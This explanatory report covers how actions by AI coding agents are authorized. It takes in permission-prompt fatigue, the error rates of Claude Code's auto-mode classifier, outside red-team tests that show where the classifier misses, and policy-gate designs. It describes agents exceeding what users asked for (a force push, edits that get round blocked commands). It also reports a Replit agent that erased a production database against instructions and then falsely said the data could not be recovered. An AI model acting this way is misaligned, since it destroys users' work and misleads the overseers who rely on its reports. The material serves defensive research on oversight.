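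The Commission has now partly answered their criticism that the Act does not specify who should weigh a search's benefits against its effects on people's rights. In its guidelines, the Commission says that both the police and the authorizing judge must do so, but the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on what the Act means.

The quality of the judge's review is also uncertain because the judge depends largely on evidence that the police choose to present. Article 5 does not require anyone to argue on behalf of the people whose faces the system will scan, or give the judge access to an independent technical expert, though national law could do both. National authorities must report the number of decisions on requests and their results to the Commission, which publishes annual reports based on aggregated data. Those figures will be hard to interpret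 without the reasons for the decisions, since a low refusal rate may mean that the police ask only in strong cases or that judges approve almost anything.

### National laws

To allow live searches, a member state must decide which purposes and crimes to include, which authority will hear requests, and how it will supervise the searches. It must notify the Commission of its rules within 30 days of adopting them. Some countries already required prior authorization for biometric systems under other laws, according to the Commission, so they may be able to build on those procedures.

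Giannini and Tas reported in December 2024 that many countries, including Italy and the Netherlands, had no special law on police processing of biometric data and had only copied a general EU provision into national law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered a copied provision too imprecise to serve as a legal basis.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* predicts that practice will differ between countries because they can choose different exceptions and define serious crimes differently. It describes what national laws must contain but not which countries have adopted them, so it doesn't show how widely police may now run live face searches. For the festival search, the police would have to show that their country's law allows live searches for drug trafficking before a judge could consider the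 request.

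## Permission prompts in Claude Code

A judge who authorizes a live face search considers one operation, with written reasons from the police, but a developer using a coding agent may have to approve hundreds of commands a day while working on something else. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally relied on these approvals. During 2026 Anthropic shifted most of them to a second AI model and published figures on how often people and the model catch dangerous commands.

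### Approving every command

Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, a simple form of action authorization in which Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and shell command.

People who have to approve many mostly harmless requests tend to stop paying attention, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

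Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to let any Python program run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts.

Developers also admit to approving requests without reading them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve without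 close review than those who had not (70% against 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though it may still be because heavy users both hear of more problems and face more prompts.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, of 115 software practitioners, in which 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers also interviewed 18 practitioners, one of whom complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

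Even an attentive developer may not learn enough from the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

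### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an option. It became the default on most individual and team plans in August, and Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, gives it as the default on every plan for interactive sessions. Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Claude Code allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user has already allowed through a narrow rule. It suspends rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
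2. It allows file edits inside the project folder, because developers can review and undo them with version-control software.
3. A classifier, which here is a language model that answers "allow" or "block", decides on almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If the first answer is "block", the classifier considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final.

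In the March design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own explanations so that the agent could not argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removed the contents of files, web pages and command results, which may contain prompt injections. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent if it finds anything suspicious.

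Without the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, the classifier cannot always determine where the agent got a detail. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have looked up the name or made it up. But in Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at recognizing overreach. Removing the user's messages as well caught the largest number of dangerous actions but also blocked things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since added a few facts to the classifier's input. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code checks whether there are any and includes the answer in the classifier's input.

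When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the person for approval again. Once the person approves an action, auto mode resumes. In March, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit, but according to Anthropic, the blocked action now stays blocked and the agent keeps working.

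OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox (a restricted environment) and that a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. OpenAI says sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of requests.

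Both products still authorize risky actions one at a time, but software makes the decision instead of a person. Developers who rely on that software are certifying it as a reviewer, so they need to know how often it is wrong. Utah would be making a similar decision if it let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions without a physician's prior review.

### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic measured the classifier's false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

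| Test material | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed about nine of them, or 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching it.

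The model behind the classifier has also changed, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March to Sonnet 5, the usual default according to the current documentation. The March figures are therefore weak evidence about the present classifier, just as a certificate for one version of an agent is weak evidence about the next.

### Ten dangerous actions among 10,000

Suppose a company's coding agents send 10,000 actions a day to the classifier and 10 of them are dangerous. At the March rates:

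false alarms = 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

misses = 10 × 0.17 = 1.7

dangerous actions blocked = 10 − 1.7 = 8.3

The classifier blocks about 48 actions a day, and only about one block in six is justified. The false-alarm rate is below half a percent, but harmless actions are so common that even this small fraction of them outnumbers the dangerous ones.

With the first stage alone, the company would have about 849 false alarms and 0.7 misses a day. The second stage prevents about 810 of those false alarms but lets through one more dangerous action. It is worthwhile if a missed action does less harm than about 780 false alarms. A false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, so 780 of them might do the company little harm compared with the loss of a production database.

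However, too many blocks also bring permission prompts back. If all the actions belonged to one session, the limit of 20 blocks would return control to a person about twice a day with both stages and about 43 times a day with the first stage alone. A developer who gets 43 mostly groundless prompts a day may soon approve them without reading them.

### General requests and particular acts

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

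One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to shared code). The agent proposed a force push, which overwrites the history stored on the shared server and can destroy other people's work. A force push is one way to clean up a pull request, but the user had not mentioned it. In other misses, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

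The error is hard to eliminate because people delegate in general terms. A developer who had to name every command would gain little by delegating. The classifier therefore has to infer which actions a request covers, and the cautious inference is often wrong too. A user who says "clean up old branches" may want the agent to delete only the copies on their own computer, or the shared ones as well.

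Anthropic's current rules require more specific consent. To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, but naming the branch as well may be. The approval normally covers only one action. This resembles dynamic linking in European payments, where the customer's code is valid only for one amount and payee. But the bank can check the code by calculation, while the classifier has to interpret a sentence.

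Prohibitions stated in conversation can also be lost. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may lose that instruction when it condenses older messages in a long session. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule that blocks the action.

### The study of 1,053 testers

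Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

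The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), so reviewers who performed like these testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier. In the example of 10 dangerous actions a day, 8.6 would get through at the testers' rate and 1.1 at auto mode's.

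Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. Approval fatigue would produce this kind of decline. However, Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, so differences between testers with short and long sessions could explain part of it.

The setting probably made the testers less careful than developers at work. They were not working on their own projects, they had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe to damage. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful. So 13.6% is a poor estimate for an engineer working on a live database.

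The study also didn't measure how often testers refused safe commands. Each tester saw one planted dangerous command, so a tester who refused every request would have scored 100%, and Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for either side. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the real cases of overreach in March often depended on what the user had meant.

Anthropic designed the study and sells the product, and it promotes auto mode partly by saying that users complete about 25% more pull requests with it. This conflict of interest is a reason to replicate the study, but a modest bias could not explain a gap as large as that between 13.6% and 89%. For obviously dangerous commands, the classifier is very likely better than a person who has been clicking through prompts.

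### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored the worst harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

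This evidence avoids the artificial setting but has other weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would fall without any reduction in harm. Anthropic gives no session counts, and the grading model might miss some of the same harms as the classifier. The comparison makes it less likely that auto mode causes a large increase in serious harm, but it doesn't establish that auto mode cuts harm by more than half.

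### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic commissioned Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder material. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous system-maintenance requests. The user's aim was clear, but the request left open which items the agent should change or how much damage a mistake could do. Among the 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorized ones.

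Part of the problem was the second tier, file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without using the classifier. These edits made up more than a third of the actions. When the usual command for a task was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, the miss rate was still 70.3% and the false-alarm rate was 31.9%. Claude Code now sends edits of certain protected files to the classifier, but edits of ordinary project files remain exempt.

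Ji and colleagues note that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were different. Auto mode as a whole missed 11% of blatantly dangerous commands, 17% of the overreach that Anthropic's employees noticed, and 81% of the unauthorized actions in tasks built around ambiguity. To predict its own losses, a company has to know which of these three categories its agents' mistakes resemble.

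A second weakness is that the text of a command may not reveal what it does. The command `make clean` runs whatever instructions a project lists under that name, which could delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which running a tool with an innocent name would damage a protected file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval, a difference that could be due to chance. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the harm rates were 14.8% and 19.7%. Auto mode also reduced the share of those tasks that the agent completed without harm, from 57.4% to 44.0%.

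The researchers ran the classifier on an OpenAI model and used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the figures may not match the product as Anthropic ships it. They were also promoting their own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a reviewing model what changed, much as Cordon does for whole tasks. Replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with this system reduced harm on the 102 tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both runs used the same agent and reviewing model, so the improvement probably came from better evidence about each command. The isolated copy has no network access, and the tests didn't include programs designed to appear harmless there and do damage later.

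Anthropic does not release the classifier separately, so outsiders cannot test it on its own. *Ajar* (2026) therefore induced Claude Code to propose particular tool calls and recorded which ones auto mode blocked. Auto mode allowed every call it tested when the instruction for the call was in the user's message. This follows from a design that treats the user's words as authorization, but it means a careless request may get little scrutiny.

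None of the independent groups repeated the comparison with people. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which 113 adults from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and still allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions.

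That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, even though the overreach was often mild. The sessions were short, the prompts described each action in plain language, and the participants had nothing to do but supervise the assistant. People can evidently do much better than 13.6% when the requests are few and easy to understand. In a second group, a model approved some actions itself and referred 10 to the participants, including all seven cases of overreach. The participants approved 46.1% of those seven. Sending the right actions to a person does not guarantee the right decisions, especially if the prompt does not indicate why the action needs attention.

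### Approving plans instead of commands

Claude Code can also propose a plan before it changes anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which it interprets as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely.

The difference between the two rates suggests that people can engage with a plan. They know what they want built and can compare it with what the agent proposes. Few can judge the hundredth shell command as confidently. However, the rates don't measure attention directly, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval, while a user may reject a safe plan that would produce the wrong feature.

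This also fits what developers say about their own interventions. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. Asked when an agent should pause, 65% chose changes to critical or security-sensitive code and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

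People may want a few checkpoints during a task as well as approval at the start. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the final result, since one early mistake can spoil everything after it. They also suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach. A developer who refuses a command to delete a database table probably doesn't want the agent to delete it another way.

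A vague plan is a poor substitute for authorizing individual actions. "Remove unused branches" could cover two branches or 200, and approving it would again mistake a general request for consent to a particular act. A plan that names the branches sets a limit that software can check each command against, just as the payroll director's credential at Terminal 3 caps the total transfer. Claude Code separates approving a plan from authorizing the actions in it. After approving a plan, the developer chooses whether to approve each edit by hand or continue in auto mode, where the classifier still checks risky commands.

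Permission for whole categories of action worked badly in Yan's experiment. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of them. When the assistant asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it two times out of three. This group blocked about 40% of the overreach, less than people who had set no rules. A category such as "spend money" covers both the airport ride someone needs and the lounge pass they never requested, so it gives less guidance than a plan for one task.

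The evidence favours asking users to approve specific plans and a small number of serious actions, and leaving decisions about routine commands to software. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Users are more likely to do that well if they haven't just answered 50 prompts about harmless commands.

### Better models and unnecessary checks

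If a model rarely proposes anything dangerous, checking each action may not be worth the trouble. Some of the strongest evidence for this comes from tests Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against several models. The average success rate against the latest Claude models was 0.09% with no permission checks and zero with auto mode's classifier. Checking made a much larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Codex's automatic review reduced the rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

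In the tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues, the choice of model also affected the rate of harm more than the choice of check. On the 682 tasks without any approval, harm occurred in 52.7% with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent and 19.7% with GLM-5.3-Flash. Auto mode lowered the GLM-5.3-Flash rate by only about five percentage points.

If a better model proposes one dangerous action a day instead of 10, the classifier will still raise about 40 false alarms a day but stop only 0.8 dangerous actions on average, so only about one block in 50 will be justified. As models improve, the interruptions and running costs will eventually exceed the harm avoided, perhaps soon for actions that are easy to reverse.

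The case is weaker for rare, serious harm. Trajectory Labs' attacks were optimized against an older Claude model, and someone attacking a current model would tailor attacks to it. The tests also covered only prompt injection, while Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly for overreach and honest mistakes. A model that behaves well on average can still behave badly most of the time in one situation, as Mythos 5 did in about 80% of runs of the simulation that Anthropic built after its break-ins. A good model may also unknowingly run a harmful script if the script's name doesn't reveal the harm.

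Claude Code already skips the classifier for file reads and most edits inside a project. As models improve, Anthropic could extend that exemption to other actions developers can easily undo, and keep the classifier for deletions on shared systems, transfers of data to outsiders and changes to live services.

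## Policy gates that check every agent action

Claude Code lets some actions through unchecked because developers can easily undo them. The principle of complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), allows no such exemptions. It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They distrusted proposals to save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since.

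They also wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually locks somebody out, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions usually lets somebody in, which normal use may never reveal. They presented these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a designer can make an exception but should be able to justify it.

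Policy gates apply complete mediation to agents by checking each tool call before it takes effect. Companies published several designs in 2026. Some use only fixed rules, while others also consider the agent's earlier actions or use AI to judge the context.

### One payment from request to record

Suppose the invoice agent proposes to pay a supplier 8,400 euros. A thorough gate, combining features of several designs, would handle the tool call as follows:

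1. It verifies the identity of the agent and of the person or department it acts for.
2. It identifies the task, here the daily payment run, and retrieves the permissions for that task.
3. It writes out the exact parameters, including the payee's account, the amount and the invoice number, and freezes them.
4. It applies the policy to those parameters and to current facts, such as the remaining budget.
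5. It decides to allow the payment, deny it or escalate it to a person.
6. It rechecks any facts that may have changed, and then software executes the frozen request.
7. It records the request, the decision and the result where the agent cannot alter them.

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design Cloudflare published in August 2026, explains why the gate has to freeze the parameters. One standard for proving that a credential belongs to its user covers a request's web address but not its contents, so the proof would remain valid if the amount in the request changed from 840 to 8,400 euros.

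A person's approval should also expire quickly and work only once. In the sample code in *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, an approval expires after 15 minutes and carries a single-use number. If anything the approver relied on has changed by the time of execution, the program stops and prepares a new request. *From Intent to Execution Grant* reports 100 trials in which 32 attempts to use the same permission arrived together. Exactly one attempt succeeded in each trial. In that design, missing, expired or conflicting evidence can never support an approval.

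A policy gate can check only the actions that pass through it. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that one agent action can set off effects in other tools, agents and services, so a check on the original call may miss what follows. Each of these further steps needs its own authorization. Permission to read a document, for example, does not include permission to send it to an outside company for processing. A script that contacts a bank directly may never make a tool call, in which case a gate on tool calls would miss it. Silverlock therefore adds a second checkpoint at the network, which blocks connections to unapproved destinations, including those from programs the agent started.

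Written instructions cannot replace a gate. UT Austin gives the example of an agent on the coding platform Replit that was told repeatedly in July 2025 to change nothing. The agent had credentials for a live database, and it erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. The log in the last step should therefore come from the gate, not from the agent's own account.

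### The Open Agent Passport

The simplest of the main designs is the Open Agent Passport, which Uchibeke published in March 2026. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. A separate "policy pack" contains the rules for one kind of action, such as refunds. Before each tool call, the gate confirms that:

- the passport is active;
- it lists this kind of action;
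- a policy pack exists for the action;
- the agent's level of identity verification is high enough;
- the call breaks none of the pack's rules.

If any of these checks fails, the gate denies the call. If they all pass but the passport requires a person's approval, the gate should escalate the call, although the reference software does not yet do this. Otherwise, the gate allows the call. If the gate cannot be reached, the call is denied by default.

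The rules can only compare values and check whether something is on a list, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. A typical pack has three to eight rules. In a test of 1,000 requests, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, not counting network time. At that speed, an agent that makes 200 calls would spend about 11 seconds waiting for the gate.

Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the reference software, tested it in a public contest. Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers, with a $5,000 prize at the hardest level. The easiest and hardest levels both used the gate, but with different policies.

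| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy allowed | Any recipient, with high limits | No capabilities and a limit of zero dollars |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |
| Share of gate decisions that were denials | 1% | 100% |

Under the permissive policy, the model declined to request a transfer in about a quarter of attempts. The gate allowed almost every request the model did make, so the model's own refusals were nearly the only defence.

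The zero under the restrictive policy is not very impressive, because a policy that allows no transfers blocks legitimate ones along with fraudulent ones. Uchibeke reports no trials with legitimate customers, so the comparison cannot show how much useful work the gate would block under a policy that a bank could use. Still, none of these participants got money past the gate, and by the rule of three, similar attackers would succeed in fewer than about 0.34% of attempts. A more informative test would mix genuine and fraudulent requests under one realistic policy and count both kinds of error, as Anthropic did for its classifier.

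### Intent certificates and useful work

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, measured both safety and useful work for a different gate. This gate uses an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the user's current request justifies. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the certificate covers reading those records, but the gate hides the bulk-export tool even if the agent's credentials would permit an export.

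The certificate can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never widen them:

permissions now = standing permissions ∩ permissions the request justifies

Only the user's own message can justify a permission, so an instruction hidden in an attachment cannot justify any. A badly written certificate may still permit more than the user requested.

Zhu and Wang tested the gate with three open-weight models, running each model three times on 34 invented tasks. In the 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the agent completed no unsafe actions, but the gate accepted 40 unsafe drafts for later review. In the 108 harmless trials, the agent never finished the task without review. It produced a draft for a person to consider in 36 trials and neither a result nor a draft in the other 72.

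The models had trouble writing precise certificates. In a separate test, they identified the kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of requests, but the resources it should cover in only 18% to 58%. Zhu and Wang calculate that stricter checks on the certificates would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts, but would also have reduced the share of harmless trials that produced a draft from 33% to 14%. Stronger models might write better certificates, but the results show how a gate can prevent harm while making an agent almost useless.

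### Cloudflare's task templates

Silverlock tries to reduce the number of decisions the gate must make by giving the agent fewer permissions in the first place. A person writes and approves a task template, a list of what an agent may do in one kind of task. When a run begins, software limits the agent to what is allowed by all three of the template, the authority of whoever started the run, and the rules set by the owners of the data. Nobody can raise this limit during the run. The company needs a template for each kind of task but not for each run.

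An agent can also lose permissions during a run, through a mechanism that Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. The policy lists events, such as reading protected data, that remove particular permissions until the run ends.

Silverlock illustrates this with a finance team's agent that runs every night. It collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares the report with two ledgers and posts a summary to a messaging channel. It may also contact the processor's support desk about certain exceptions. One night goes as follows:

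1. The agent receives a credential for ten minutes. It may fetch the report, read the two ledgers, contact support and post the summary.
2. The agent requests the report, which the policy classifies as protected. The gate holds the report back while it removes access to the processor and the support desk. It releases the report only after every checkpoint has confirmed the change.
3. The agent reads the ledgers. One entry contains a prompt injection that tells it to send the full account history to the support desk.
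4. The agent tries to do so. The template originally allowed contact with support, but the agent has lost that permission, so the gate refuses. The network would also block a direct connection.
5. The agent posts its summary to the finance channel. The summary can contain only a status and totals, with no free text.

The account history stays inside the company even though the injection has completely fooled the model. But Silverlock acknowledges that a broad policy will also block harmless work, and the example suggests how. The agent would normally find an exception by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it can no longer contact support. A newly authorized task would have to contact support instead, and the protected data could enter that task only if the task started with equivalent restrictions or an authorized step had declassified the data.

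A task template approves many runs in advance, but it approves a task, not a model. The check at each call still authorizes the individual action. Silverlock considers the design unsolved for agents that serve several people at once. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, the agent must not reuse Alice's answer for Bob, and no widely deployed system is known to enforce this from start to finish. *The Agent Access Model* gives no test results for the design as a whole.

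### Google's Beyond Zero

Google's approach gives AI judgement a larger role. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a system that checks each action on each piece of data, whether an employee or an agent takes it. Fixed rules set a minimum level of protection, and an AI system can add restrictions based on context.

Because the gate has to decide quickly, AI prepares much of the context beforehand. It uses personnel and project records to infer who is working on what, and estimates how sensitive each document is. The gate can allow an action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as asking the user to touch a security key or get approval from the data's owner. A slower analysis covers longer series of actions and may suspend some or all of a user's access.

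In Google's example, an employee's agent, SalesGenie, has permission to read sales reports but tries to open a secret strategy document. Google's older system would allow this because the employee and the agent both have valid identities and permission to use the application. Beyond Zero finds that the employee works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast and has recently tried to open other unrelated files. It also finds that only the strategy and finance teams normally use the document. The employee must therefore confirm that the request was intentional and get approval from the team that owns the data. The employee fails these challenges, and the system restricts their access.

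This gate relies heavily on a fixed rule that anyone who opens data in the highest secrecy category must have a matching work assignment. AI helps supply the facts used by the rule, so if it puts a document in too low a category, the rule will not apply.

AI judgement is more useful where nobody has written a suitable rule. Valente and Zalewski describe an administrator who suddenly looks up basic facts about a familiar system and then performs many risky operations in quick succession. Each operation might be permitted, but together they suggest that someone has stolen the administrator's account. Using AI to detect this pattern brings back the problem of classifier error rates. Silverlock also warns that an attacker who controls the text an agent reads can influence another system's estimate of the agent's intent.

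Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *Going Beyond Zero*, report that early use inside Google has improved the detection of access abuse, but they give no figures. The three designs compare as follows:

| | Open Agent Passport | Agent Access Model | Beyond Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis for decisions | Fixed limits in the agent's passport | A reviewed template for the task | Fixed rules and AI judgement of context |
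| Effect of earlier actions | None in version 1.0 | They can remove permissions for the rest of the run | They can lead to challenges or loss of access |
| Role of people during a run | None yet in the reference software | Approval of selected high-risk actions within the ceiling | Response to challenges, and review of a few serious cases |
| Published evidence | A contest with 1,151 sessions | A worked example | Worked examples and a general statement about internal use |

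A company could combine them. Silverlock suggests using task templates to limit what an AI system like Google's has to judge.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits of monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. They can enforce only "safety properties", which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Such a rule has to meet three conditions:

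- It judges each run separately. A set of runs Π satisfies the policy exactly when P(σ) is true for every run σ in Π.
- Later steps cannot repair a violation. If P(τ) is false for a partial run τ, it is also false for every continuation of τ.
- Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If P(σ) is false, it is already false for some finite beginning of σ.

"Never pay more than 5,000 euros at once" meets all three conditions. So does Schneider's example rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows both actions. Reading a file moves it to a second state, in which it stops any attempt to send. The Trust Ratchet works similarly but can remove some destinations and keep others.

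The rule "Pay every valid invoice eventually" is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove that the agent has broken it. However long the agent has waited, it could still pay later. A 30-day deadline would make the failure detectable, but stopping the agent on day 31 would leave the supplier unpaid.

Rules about information flow fail the first condition. Suppose an agent reads the secret price of a planned takeover and then orders 25 chairs. The order leaks information about the price if a different price would have led the agent to order a different number. A gate that sees only this run cannot check this. Testers can gather evidence of such a leak before the agent is used, by giving copies of it the same task with different prices and comparing their orders.

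A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as forbidding orders after the agent reads the price, but this also blocks harmless orders. Schneider pointed out that the strictest possible policy, which allows no runs, never violates a safety property. The restrictive policy in Uchibeke's contest came close to that.

### Harmless steps and permitted mistakes

Some harm comes from actions that would each be acceptable alone, such as a series of payments that together overspend a budget. A monitor can stop the payment that would exceed the limit if it keeps a running total of spending across all the agents and runs that draw on the budget.

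Version 1.0 of the Open Agent Passport evaluates each call separately. Its sample passport includes a daily cap, but the rules do not track the running total needed to enforce it. Uchibeke plans to add rolling totals in the next version. The Trust Ratchet tracks earlier events within a run, but starts afresh with the next night's run. If a template allowed up to 1,000 euros of payments a night, an agent could send a thief 900 euros every night and lose 27,000 euros in a month without breaking the limit. A separate monthly total would catch this. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name limits on cumulative actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

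Other harmful combinations can't be caught by checking a total. An agent might raise a supplier's credit limit, close an old complaint about the supplier and change who receives fraud alerts. Each change could be routine, but together they could leave a dishonest supplier with more credit and less supervision. A gate with fixed rules can block the combination only if someone has written a rule against it. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that check relationships between calls, but these work only if the monitor receives all the relevant events. An AI system like Google's might detect an unfamiliar pattern, although perhaps only after some of the changes had taken effect.

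A single permitted action can also be a bad decision. Suppose the agent orders 500 chairs from an approved supplier a week before an agreed discount begins. The order meets the rules on supplier, price and budget, so the gate allows it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* states that its permissions do not establish that the system understood the user correctly, that the evidence was true or that the result was good.

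The company could add a rule about upcoming discounts, but it cannot write a rule for every poor decision without doing most of the agent's work itself. Certification tests should catch this kind of poor judgement.

### Permissions for an approved configuration

A gate can also check whether the agent making a request is still the one the company certified. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Erik P's response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, includes a proposal for this that went to NIST in January 2026.

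Under the proposal, software calculates a fingerprint of the approved agent from its model, surrounding software, list of tools and settings. An issuer signs a credential containing this fingerprint, the permitted kinds of action, the validity dates and the responsible parties. Before each high-impact action, the gate compares the agent's current fingerprint with the approved one. If the company has changed the model or added a tool, the gate refuses the action, even if the action is routine. If everything matches, the gate issues a short-lived permission for that request.

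For an action *a* at time *t*, the combined rule could be:

allow(a, t) only if F(t) = F_approved, the certificate is valid at t, and policy(a, facts at t) = allow

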